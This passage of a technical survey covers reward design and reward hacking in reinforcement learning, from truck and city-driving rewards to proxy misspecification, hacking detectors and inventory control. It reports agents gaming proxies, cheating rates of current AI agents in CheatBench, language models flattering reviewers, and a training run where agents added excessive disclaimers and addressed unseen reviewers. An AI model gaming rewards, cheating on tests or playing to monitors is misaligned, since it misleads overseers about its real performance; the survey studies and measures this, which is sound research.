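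The study's filter blocks unsafe lane changes, accounting for the four seconds a change takes. It restricts the truck's actions without changing the prices. When the researchers removed the filter, they found fewer policies that avoided collisions.

They then tested 500 weightings on five trips each. On an empty road, the cheapest policies that delivered cost 3.74 euros per trip, compared with the calculated minimum of 3.68, and drove at about 21 metres per second rather than the ideal 24. In medium and heavy traffic, the lowest cost per metre was the same to the nearest hundredth of a cent.

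The extremes worked less well. The fastest policy averaged 23 metres per second and spent 4.15 euros. The two policies that drove slowly until time ran out had the lowest running costs, at 2.95 and 2.98 euros, so ranking the results by total cost would favour trucks that never arrive. Once the payment is included, the best policies earn 0.67 euros per trip and the two failures each lose nearly 3 euros.

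This approach changes the goal unless the three rewards are weighted equally. All three are in euros, so equal weights reproduce the real profit, and any other weighting amounts to a change in prices. For example, giving energy three times as much weight as time lowers the cheapest speed from 24.0 to 16.7 metres per second, as tripling the price of electricity would.

Because the weights sum to one, raising the weight on time or energy can lower the weight on safety. With equal weights, the break-even crash risk is about 0.35% per trip. If a dispatcher who wants a faster truck gives time a weight of 0.8 and safety and energy 0.1 each, the break-even risk roughly triples, to about 1.1%. A designer could limit this effect by fixing the weight on safety and letting the user trade only time against energy.

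Discounting distorts this reward as well. The study uses a discount factor of 0.98, so a payment 125 seconds away counts for 8% of its value. With equal weights, the ideal trip is worth −1.00 euros and standing still is worth −0.68, so an agent that perfectly maximised the discounted profit would never set off. The policies that delivered most cheaply therefore probably came from other weightings, which gave the agent a stronger incentive to arrive.

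If so, the method succeeded for much the same reason as the inflated payment. It trains on many different rewards and then uses the true costs to choose among the results, which is an efficient way to search for what Sorg and colleagues called the optimal reward. Even a haulier who only ever wants one trade-off therefore has a good reason to use it.

The study gives little evidence about safety. The researchers kept only the policies that had no collisions, but each had driven only five trips at a given traffic level. A policy that crashed on 45% of its trips would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing five without a crash.

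### A simpler reward and more data

The methods so far all help agents with limited experience. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) asked in *CaRL* whether an agent with far more experience could do without this help. They used PPO to train a small network to drive through cities in the CARLA simulator, given a top-down view of the road and traffic.

For comparison, they used the often-copied reward from Roach, a 2021 driving agent. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the terms of one version. At each step, the car earns up to 1 point for matching a target speed, which handwritten rules calculate from the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users. It loses half a point for each metre it strays from the centre of its route, and also loses points for facing the wrong way or steering abruptly. If it collides with something or breaks a traffic rule, the run ends and it loses 1 point,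 plus another point for each metre per second of its speed.

Jaeger and colleagues found that cars trained on Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns full points. CARLA's lights often have long red phases and short green ones, so a car that stays stopped through a green light misses only a few points before it starts earning them again, and it doesn't risk a collision.

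A rough calculation shows why an untrained agent would favor waiting. Suppose the light is red 80% of the time. A waiting car then earns an average of 0.8 points per step, while a car that otherwise drives perfectly earns 1 point per step until it crashes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, waiting has the higher expected return for any car that would crash more than about once every 40 seconds. Most cars probably would crash that often early in training.

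The habit faded in many of the cars as they learned to drive, but a trace of it remained. In one example, a fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red.

Their own reward removes the points for standing still. At each step it is

r = RC × p − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. The factor p is 1 for proper driving and smaller if the car speeds, drives uncomfortably, comes close to a collision or strays from its lane. Serious failures, such as colliding or running a red light, end the run. T is a further penalty of 1 point for colliding or running a red light, and is zero otherwise.

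Jaeger and colleagues say that the reward specifies what to do and not how to do it. That is mostly true, but p does fall as the car moves away from the centre of its lane. They added this penalty because the car ignored lane markings without it. Since p can only reduce the points for progress, a car can't earn points just by staying in the middle of its lane.

The results depended on the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps PPO averages over each time it adjusts the network. Each driving score below is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

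| Training | Roach's reward | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million steps, mini-batches of 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 10 million steps, mini-batches of 1,024 | 2 | 38 |
| 300 million steps, mini-batches of 16,384 | Not reported | 64 |

The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped when mini-batches were small, but cars trained on it with larger mini-batches got stuck. For much of training they stayed still on many routes, which scored well on position and direction, and by the end they had begun to accelerate but not to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small mini-batches make learning noisier and that this noise, which large mini-batches average out, may help the agent escape a mediocre policy. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel, which is how the team reached 300 million steps in a week on one server.

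The comparison at 1,024 is strong evidence about the reward, since each result averages five training runs. The final score of 64 also reflects more data and a wider view of the road. With the wider view but only 10 million steps, the car scored 31. A planner with handwritten rules scored 73, although it had advance information about which dangerous situations each route contained.

The reward does not count fuel, wages or arrival time, and only discounting gives the agent an incentive to hurry, as with the truck's speed-based reward.

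### Would CaRL's reward keep a car parked?

CaRL's reward fails the test of comparing a crash with a parked car, because the crash usually scores higher. A car that crashes halfway along a route earns 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the crash, finishing with 49. A car that stays parked has its run ended after 90 seconds with no penalty and gets 0. The training routes are about a kilometre long, so a car that crashes after little more than 10 metres already scores more than a parked one, and the reward never favours parking, however high the risk of a crash.

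CaRL rewards the car for each metre it drives and never deducts that reward later. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty small so that agents early in training would not learn to stay still. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of later rewards. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon for those rewards is only about ten seconds. At the car's average test speed of 16 kilometres per hour, a crash therefore forfeits between 4 and 5 points of later reward.

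A designer could raise the crash penalty, T, once the car drives well. T would have to be more than 50 for a crash halfway along the route to rank below parking, and 9,950 to bring the break-even crash risk down to 1% per route.

The benchmark has the same flaw, because a car that never moves gets a driving score of 0 and any car that makes some progress before crashing gets more. Jaeger and colleagues succeeded in designing a reward for which the best behavior is also best on the benchmark, but the benchmark was never meant for deciding whether a car should set off.

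The researchers also trained a version for nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, where every run lasts 15 seconds. Some cars finished their route early and then had no reason to avoid a crash, and the agents drove aggressively. The researchers therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for surviving and 40 for progress. A parked car now gets 60 points and one that crashes halfway gets about 50, so parking scores higher than crashing, as it should. But driving still scores higher on average than parking unless the risk of a crash exceeds 79%.

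Another nuPlan result suggests that a more complex reward can sometimes work better than a simple one. When Jaeger and colleagues used a reward that added separate points for progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger, weighted as in nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training data, the car's score in responsive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. In early tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the car drive worse. They attribute the difference to nuPlan starting each run with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, so the agent can't settle into never driving.

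### Later results

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a reward based on CaRL's to improve a car that had first learned to drive from camera images by imitating recorded expert driving. On the benchmark that CaRL used, 100 million steps of reinforcement learning raised the car's driving score from 18.43 to 39.89 and the share of routes it completed successfully from 0% to 25%. The study did not compare different rewards, so the improvement may come more from the extra training than from the choice of reward. Starting from imitation, as Knox and colleagues had suggested, also meant that the car never had to discover driving by chance.

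Lim and colleagues kept Roach's reward but gave the agent less to learn. The agent chooses an acceleration and a position in the lane, and conventional software plans a smooth path and steers the car along it. On two older CARLA benchmarks, this agent beat earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning, including the released version of CaRL. Those benchmarks have slower traffic than the one CaRL was built for, so the result doesn't show which reward is better. It is consistent with the truck study, where leaving acceleration to conventional software also helped.

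No one has yet trained an agent on a reward in euros for close to as many steps as CaRL. The truck agents trained for at most 1.7 million steps, less than a hundredth of CaRL's 300 million. With more training, the truck agents might learn to avoid crashes when the reward uses real prices. They might also correctly learn that, with a discount factor of 0.99, delivering the load is hardly worthwhile.

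## When a proxy comes apart from the goal, and how to notice

A larger network or a longer training run usually helps an agent score higher on its reward, even if the reward is faulty. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran some of the first systematic experiments on how this affects the real goal. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks, then scored the agents on the real goal. In one task, the agent controls a few cars in traffic among simulated human drivers. In the others, it sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

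| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did larger networks do worse on the real goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of trip time | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, suddenly |
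| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Wrong weights | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | Wrong weights | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | Wrong measure | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Wrong measure | Yes, gradually |

A proxy with wrong weights includes the right things but in the wrong proportions. If a city wants short trips and low emissions but barely penalises acceleration, its cars will waste fuel to save a few seconds. A proxy with the wrong measure uses a poor substitute for the goal, as with the traffic light that kept cars from braking by holding them at red. A proxy with the wrong scope measures too little of the system. For example, a city that tracks speeds only on its highways may push queues onto local streets.

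### The car that never merged

In one traffic task, the gowas a short average trip and the proxy was a high average speed. The agent controlled cars that had to join a motorway from a ramp. Agents with small networks merged them, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the motorway were far more numerous and no longer had to slow down.

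Suppose ten cars each have 1 kilometre to drive. If they all merge smoothly and drive at 20 metres per second, the mean speed is 20 and the mean trip takes 50 seconds. Now suppose one car stops on the ramp while the other nine drive at 25. The mean speed rises to 22.5. The nine cars finish in 40 seconds each, and the tenth is still waiting when the simulation ends after 300 seconds. If its trip counts as 300 seconds, the mean trip time is

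(9 × 40 + 300) / 10 = 66 seconds

The proxy has improved by 12.5%, while the real goal has become 32% worse.

A short wait on the ramp would have been good driving. If the tenth car waited less than 100 seconds for a gap and then drove at 25 metres per second, the mean trip time would still be below 50 seconds. But the mean speed while the others drive past is 22.5 metres per second however long the car waits, so the proxy doesn't penalise a long wait. Total distance driven divided by total time spent ranks the two cases correctly, at 20 metres per second for the first and 13.6 for the second.

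Pan and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on extrapolating trends from weaker agents, because behaviour can change abruptly as agents become more capable. A haulier that gives its truck agent a larger neural network should therefore repeat its tests, even if the reward hasn't changed.

### Proxies that did no harm

Larger networks did no harm with four of the proxies. Three of these included the right things but weighted them incorrectly. The fourth rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, although the real goal was the game's score, which players raise by destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they earned points by passing checkpoints rather than by destroying enemies.

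Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking where the proxy and the real goal were highly correlated, and the most where the correlation was negative. But a clearly positive correlation did not always prevent it.

Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four with a wrong measure. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the truck's prices show a similar pattern, since a wrong wage does far less harm than a missing one. Wrong weights can still do harm, as in Riverraid, where longer training on the proxy with too little weight on smooth flying eventually lowered the real score, although using a larger network had not.

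In the glucose task, which measure is the proxy depends on whose goal the designer adopts. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and used health risk as the proxy. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so their treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead made health the goal and cost the proxy. Its agent saved money on insulin but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

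### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the real goal. If J is a policy's average return, this means that there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′)

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A reward of 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is safe, provided the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

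The same reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the real goal. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the real goal. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second is more useful.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the real goal does or give them all the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result still holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

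The argument is simplest if the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of a run. Suppose the proxy and the goal never rank two policies in opposite orders. We can mix a policy that is best on both with one that is worst on both, using the best with probability λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise from minimum to maximum. Any other policy therefore ties with some mixture on the proxy, at λ = α, and with some mixture on the goal, at λ = β. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between those two would score higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rankings are identical.

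If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, such as ten fixed timetables, a proxy can be useful and unhackable without matching the goal exactly.

By this definition, a reward in euros is hackable if it omits even one cost that the agent can change independently of the rest, so the theorem helps little in choosing between rewarding speed and rewarding euros. Skalse and colleagues also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that an agent may never find in training.

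*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often training on a proxy does harm, using small artificial tasks with randomly generated goals and proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the score on the real goal rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy more strongly.

They explain this with geometry. Each policy is a point in a many-dimensional space, located by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction in the space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and at first the real score also rises if the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lead away from the goal. The risk increases as training continues, because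 the policy keeps reaching new faces and changing direction.

### How a small reward for a means can take over

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a shaping reward can completely determine an agent's behaviour even when it is small compared with the reward for the goal.

The example has three states. The agent earns nothing in the first, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the second state, which is a means to the goal and where it loses 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the third state, the goal, where it earns M points and returns to the start.

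If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the first state and one in each of the others. It averages 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer replaces the 1-point penalty in the second state with a reward of 5 points, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Moving on now earns about 1.03 points per step, but staying in the second state earns 5, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever. Under the original reward, that policy scores −1 per step, the lowest possible.

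If b is the reward for the second state, staying there is the best policy when

b > εM / (1 + ε)

Here the threshold is 0.99 points, less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

The problem arises because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at an intermediate step indefinitely. In freight, for example, a truck may have to drive for hours between payments for deliveries, but it can wait outside the customer's gate for any length of time. If the reward includes a bonus for every second near the gate, the truck may earn more by waiting than by delivering. Cars that learned to wait at green lights also exploited points for standing still. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, at least without discounting.

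Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the three-state example, but they describe similar failures in more complex tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward, learned from human feedback, gave it points for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. People often prefer an action because of what they expect to follow, and common methods of learning rewards from their choices can treat that expectation as a reward for the action itself.

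### Keeping score on the real goal

The simplest way to notice that a proxy has diverged from the goal is to measure both during training. In a simulator this may take very little effort, as with scoring the truck agents at the true prices.

An agent that scores poorly on the real goal may have hacked its reward, or it may have failed to learn. The crawling truck did badly even on its own reward, so it had failed to learn. In a case like that, changing the training may be enough. The cars that stopped on the ramp did well on their own reward but badly on the real goal, and in that case the designer should change the reward.

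Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automated this kind of monitoring in 15 environments, including games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. Some of their detectors check for a change in the ratio of the proxy score to the real score, a fall in the correlation between them, or sudden jumps in the reward. On 2,156 expert-labelled runs, the detectors caught 81.7% of hacking cases, and 78.4% of the runs they flagged were real cases. Mitigation measures cut hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. Shihab and colleagues found this harder in more realistic simulations, where conditions change, false alarms are a serious problem and agents may adapt to the detectors.

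If the real score starts to fall, the designer can stop training and keep an earlier version of the agent. Karwowski and colleagues developed a stopping rule for designers who can't measure the real goal but can put an upper limit on the angle between it and the proxy. Training stops when the proxy score gained per unit of change in the policy falls below a threshold based on that limit.

The rule prevented every fall in the real score in the experiments. But it stops training as soon as the score on any goal within the assumed angle could fall, so it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the task. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the guarantee fails.

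### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to let the agent improve its proxy score but penalise it for straying too far from a policy that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour, as when higher average speeds go with shorter trips in normal human driving. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy but scoring lower on the real goal than the trusted policy does.

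They prove a lower limit on how much the real score improves. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the goal under the trusted policy. Let P be the new policy's gain on the proxy and G its gain on the goal, each measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

χ² measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour would be for the trusted policy. If the situations and actions that the new policy produces are, on average, three times as common under the new policy as under the trusted one, χ² is 2. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement as long as χ² is below about 2.8. A human driver would almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a policy that does this has a very large χ², and the formula doesn't guarantee that it is an improvement.

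The table shows real scores from three of the tasks, and higher scores are better. Each score is the median of five training runs with the best penalty strength. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Glucose | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
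| Trained on the proxy, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the real goal | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, an agent trained on the proxy without a penalty had a score about 25 times as bad as the trusted policy's. With a penalty for unusual situations and actions, the agent achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the real goal would have brought. In the epidemic task it achieved only 11%, so the method can avoid a disaster and still miss most of the possible improvement.

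Penalising unusual actions alone didn't help in the glucose task. Giving slightly less insulin than usual is a small change each time, but these changes add up to a dangerous glucose level. A driving agent could cause similar trouble by leaving a slightly smaller gap at every step.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that agents trained with this method still entered some situations that the trusted policy never visited. They traced this to too little training of the network that estimates how unusual a situation is. They also object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by checking the real score, which a designer may be unable to measure in practice.

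Their own method trains the agent for the worst real goal that is consistent with an assumed correlation. It gave better worst-case results than the earlier method, including in traffic. One version assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and acceleration, and finds the weights under which the agent would score worst, so the designer knows what to check. This version lost much of its advantage when the real goal included a quantity left out of the sum, and unpriced costs would cause the same problem.

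A trusted policy can also help repair the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), a person compares pairs of runs, one from the trained agent and one from a trusted policy, and picks the better run in each pair. The method uses these choices to learn a correction to the proxy, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour the person disliked, and then retrains the agent.

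Agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the trusted policy in all four tasks. In traffic, the method roughly matched the best alternatives, and in the other tasks it beat them all at some stage. A computer with access to the real goal made the comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method works with people. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse again.

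For the truck, SUMO's built-in driving model would be an obvious choice of trusted policy. It loses money at the study's prices, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even a poor policy can be useful for comparison.

### Spotting unusual behaviour

If nobody can measure the real goal, a monitor can still look for behaviour that differs sharply from a trusted policy's. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compare a policy's choices with the trusted policy's in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

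The best result was 88.9%, on a traffic task, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the merge task with average speed as the proxy, two detectors that averaged the differences over the run scored 52.7% and 55.4%, while one that used their range scored 71.4%. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but they suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on a single detector.

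Training methods for language models often penalise a model for moving away from a reference version of itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can exploit a flaw in the reward, for instance by adopting a flattering tone, while barely moving away from that reference. Monitoring a model's internal activity may give earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appeared in this activity before the final output, though it tested only one benchmark and a few model families.

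### More capable agents and better monitors

Language models can also monitor other agents by reading records of what they did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 5,000 records, and the best two were right about 93% of the time. On long records of agents using tools, the four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other records, and the share of hacking they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor is better at telling reward hacking from honest failure, which is also the distinction that matters for the crawling truck.

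The agents have become more capable too. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments and an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Earlier models cheated less even when they found the opportunity, which fits the pattern in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Still, the low rate for Opus 5.5 suggests that more capable agents don't have to cheat more.

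Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. Tests of a driving agent have the same limit, because a loophole may depend on a road layout or traffic pattern that the tests don't include.

Developers also find reward hacking during training. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. The agents had also begun to address reviewers who did not appear in their instructions.

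## Stock control: profit against service-level targets

In stock control, a designer can calculate exactly how much profit is lost by using a proxy. Retailers often judge stock control by the service level, such as the share of weeks in which a product doesn't run out, and set a target of, say, 95%. The target contains no prices, but a shop that pursues it acts as if each lost sale had a particular cost, which can be found for a simple product with one line of algebra.

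### What a 95% target costs

Suppose a shop buys a seasonal item for 6, sells it for 10, and can sell any leftovers at the end of the season for 2. It orders once, before it knows the demand, which follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

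If the shop orders too little, it loses a profit of 4 on every customer it turns away. This is the underage cost, u. If it orders too much, it loses 4 on every unit left over, which is the overage cost, o. Adding one more unit to an order of Q gains u if demand turns out to be higher than Q, and loses o if it doesn't. The extra unit is worth buying as long as

P(demand > Q) × u > P(demand ≤ Q) × o

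The best order is the one at which the two sides are equal, so

P(demand ≤ Q) = u / (u + o)

Here the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5, so the shop should order 100 units. On average, it then turns away 12 customers and has 12 units left over. The lost sales cost it 48 on average, and so do the leftover units. It would earn an average of 400 if it knew the demand in advance, so its profit averages about 304.

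To have a 95% chance of meeting all demand, the shop must order about 149 units. On average, it then turns away less than one customer but has 50 units left over, and its profit falls to about 198. This order maximizes profit only if u / (u + 4) equals 0.95, which means the total loss from each missed sale, u, would have to be 76. The missed sale itself loses 4 in profit, so the other 72 would have to come from lost future purchases. At a profit of 4 per purchase, the shop would have to lose 18 later purchases for each sale it misses.

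| Chance of meeting all demand | Order | Average profit | Implied loss of future custom per lost sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 304 | 0 |
| 80% | 125 | 272 | 12 |
| 90% | 138 | 235 | 32 |
| 95% | 149 | 198 | 72 |
| 99% | 170 | 120 | 392 |

The implied loss rises steeply as the service-level target approaches 100%, so a manager who raises the target from 95% to 99% to be safe multiplies that loss by more than five.

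A 95% service level can also mean that the shop meets 95% of demand, rather than all demand in 95% of periods. An order of 118 meets this target and earns about 287. It implies that a lost sale costs about 7 in future business, a tenth of the figure under the other definition. Two designers could therefore both train an agent for "95% service" and get very different orders because they defined it differently.

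The same target can be too low. If the item keeps, the shop can sell leftovers next week, and the overage cost is only the cost of holding a unit until then, say 0.06, or 1% of the purchase price. With weekly orders and quick delivery, the best chance of meeting demand is then 4/4.06, or 98.5%, even if a disappointed customer always comes back. A shop that uses a single target for all its goods will therefore tend to overstock those that spoil and understock those that keep.

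### Amazon's agent, paid in cash flow

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained an agent to decide each week how much of each product Amazon should buy. The reward for one product in one week is

r = p × min(D, I) − c × a

Here p is the selling price, D is the demand, I is the stock available that week, c is the cost of buying a unit, and a is the number of units ordered. The number of units sold is the smaller of D and I. The formula has no term for storage, running out of stock or disappointing a customer.

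The only running cost of holding stock comes from discounting, because the retailer pays for a unit now and collects the revenue later. The discount factor was a training aid that distorted the prices for the truck, but it can reflect a real cost for a retailer. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023), a later Amazon study with nearly the same reward, describes it as the opportunity cost to the business. This cost is small, since at 10% a year, a unit that costs 6 and sells for 10 is worth buying even if it sits in the warehouse for five years.

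Madeka and colleagues built a training simulator from Amazon's records. They assume that demand, prices and delivery times don't depend on how much Amazon orders, so the simulator can replay a product's history with different orders. For each week, it adds arriving deliveries to the stock, subtracts demand and calculates the profit. They used 80,000 products, with 104 weeks of data for training and the following 19 weeks for testing.

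The agent learned from plain cash flows, which the truck agent had failed to do. One reason is that its training method, DirectBackprop, can use the stock equations to calculate how a slightly larger order in any week would have changed the total profit, and so can adjust the network directly instead of finding better orders by trial and error. This can't be the whole explanation, because three general-purpose algorithms that learn by trial and error also beat the newsvendor rule. The reward is probably also easier to learn from than the truck agent's, because sales bring in money nearly every week and no single mistake costs hundreds of times as much as a good decision earns.

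In the test, starting from the stock that the newsvendor rule would have left, the DirectBackprop agent earned 79% of what a buyer with perfect foresight would have earned. The newsvendor rule earned 65%, and a modified version that allows for the time between orders and deliveries earned 74%. Much of the gain over the original rule was therefore available without learning.

Amazon then ran a 26-week trial in which it randomly assigned 10,000 products to the agent or to the company's existing system, which used a newsvendor rule. The agent held 12% less stock, give or take 6 points, and the difference in revenue was not statistically significant. Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error for revenue and don't report profit, which they trained the agent to maximize. Less stock at the same revenue should mean more profit, but a small, undetected fall in sales could have offset some of the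 saving.

Trials that assign products at random can also give misleading results if the products compete for space. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) analyses trials of demand forecasts when unmet demand is lost and capacity is limited. If the new forecasts are mainly higher or lower than the old ones, such trials tend to overstate the benefit of switching every product. If the forecasts differ mainly in how widely their errors spread, the bias disappears in large trials. Amazon compared two buying policies, not two forecasts, so this result is a reason to treat the 12% with caution but can't be used to correct it.

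Suppliers often deliver only part of an order or send it in several shipments, and a simulator that assumes full deliveries undervalues spare stock. Andaz and colleagues made the simulator more realistic by modelling these incomplete and split deliveries, and their reward charges only for units the supplier provides. In a further trial at a large online retailer, the resulting agent outperformed conventional systems.

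Other designers change when the reward accounts for the cost of stock. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) trains an agent to restock vehicles for sale and deducts each vehicle's purchase cost from the reward when the vehicle is sold rather than when it is ordered. Otherwise, large payments would dominate the reward long before any revenue arrived. The drawback is that the purchase cost of a vehicle that never sells is never deducted, so only holding costs discourage overstocking.

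### Sales that nobody sees

A till records only sales, so if a shop sells its last unit on Wednesday, its records don't show how many people wanted one on Thursday. An agent that treats recorded sales as demand will therefore order too little.

The mistake also grows when it is repeated. The shop in the newsvendor example orders 100 and sells 88 on average. If it mistook 88 for the average demand and ordered that many next season, it would sell about 81, then order 81 the season after. Each order would look right because it matched the sales in the shop's records.

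Madeka and colleagues use page views to correct for this. For example, if 4% of visits to a product's page lead to a purchase when the product is in stock, and the page gets 500 visits while it is out of stock, they add 20 to the estimate of demand. The method assumes that those visits would have led to purchases at the same rate if the product had been in stock, which may fail if people check the page repeatedly while they wait. It also can't be used for physical shops, which have no page views.

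### Guessing at goodwill

When a product is out of stock, some customers wait, some buy a substitute from the same shop, and some go elsewhere and don't return. Madeka and colleagues cite survey evidence that only 15% to 23% of customers are willing to wait. A customer who buys a substitute may cost the shop nothing, but one who moves their weekly grocery shopping to a competitor could easily cost the shop more than 72.

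*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), another Amazon study, lists lost goodwill among the costs of holding too little stock. A penalty for lost goodwill is easy to add to the reward, but its size is hard to choose, and the order depends strongly on that size, as the table above shows.

Replaying past data can't give the amount either. The method assumes that demand doesn't depend on the retailer's orders, so an agent in the simulator could run out of stock every other week without losing any future demand. The retailer would have to estimate the loss separately, for instance by tracking what customers buy in the months after they find something out of stock.

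### Putting a price on shelf space

Products share a warehouse, but Amazon's original reward does not account for its limited space. The agent can choose orders that are sensible for each product on its own but add up to several times what the warehouse can hold.

A charge for space fixes this. In the newsvendor example, suppose the shop has room for only 80 units. If it charges itself 2 for each unit it stocks, the underage cost falls to 2 and the overage cost rises to 6. The most profitable chance of meeting all demand is then 2/8, which makes the best order 80 units. Economists call such a charge a shadow price. It stands for the profit that another product could have earned in the same space, though nobody actually pays it.

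Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, added shadow prices to Amazon's reward:

r′ = r − λ₁ × (storage used) − λ₂ × (receiving capacity used)

A second neural network forecasts the prices needed to keep total stock within the limits, and the buying agent receives those forecasts when it orders. If a warehouse is about to fill up, the price of space rises and the agent buys less of the products that earn the least for the space they take up.

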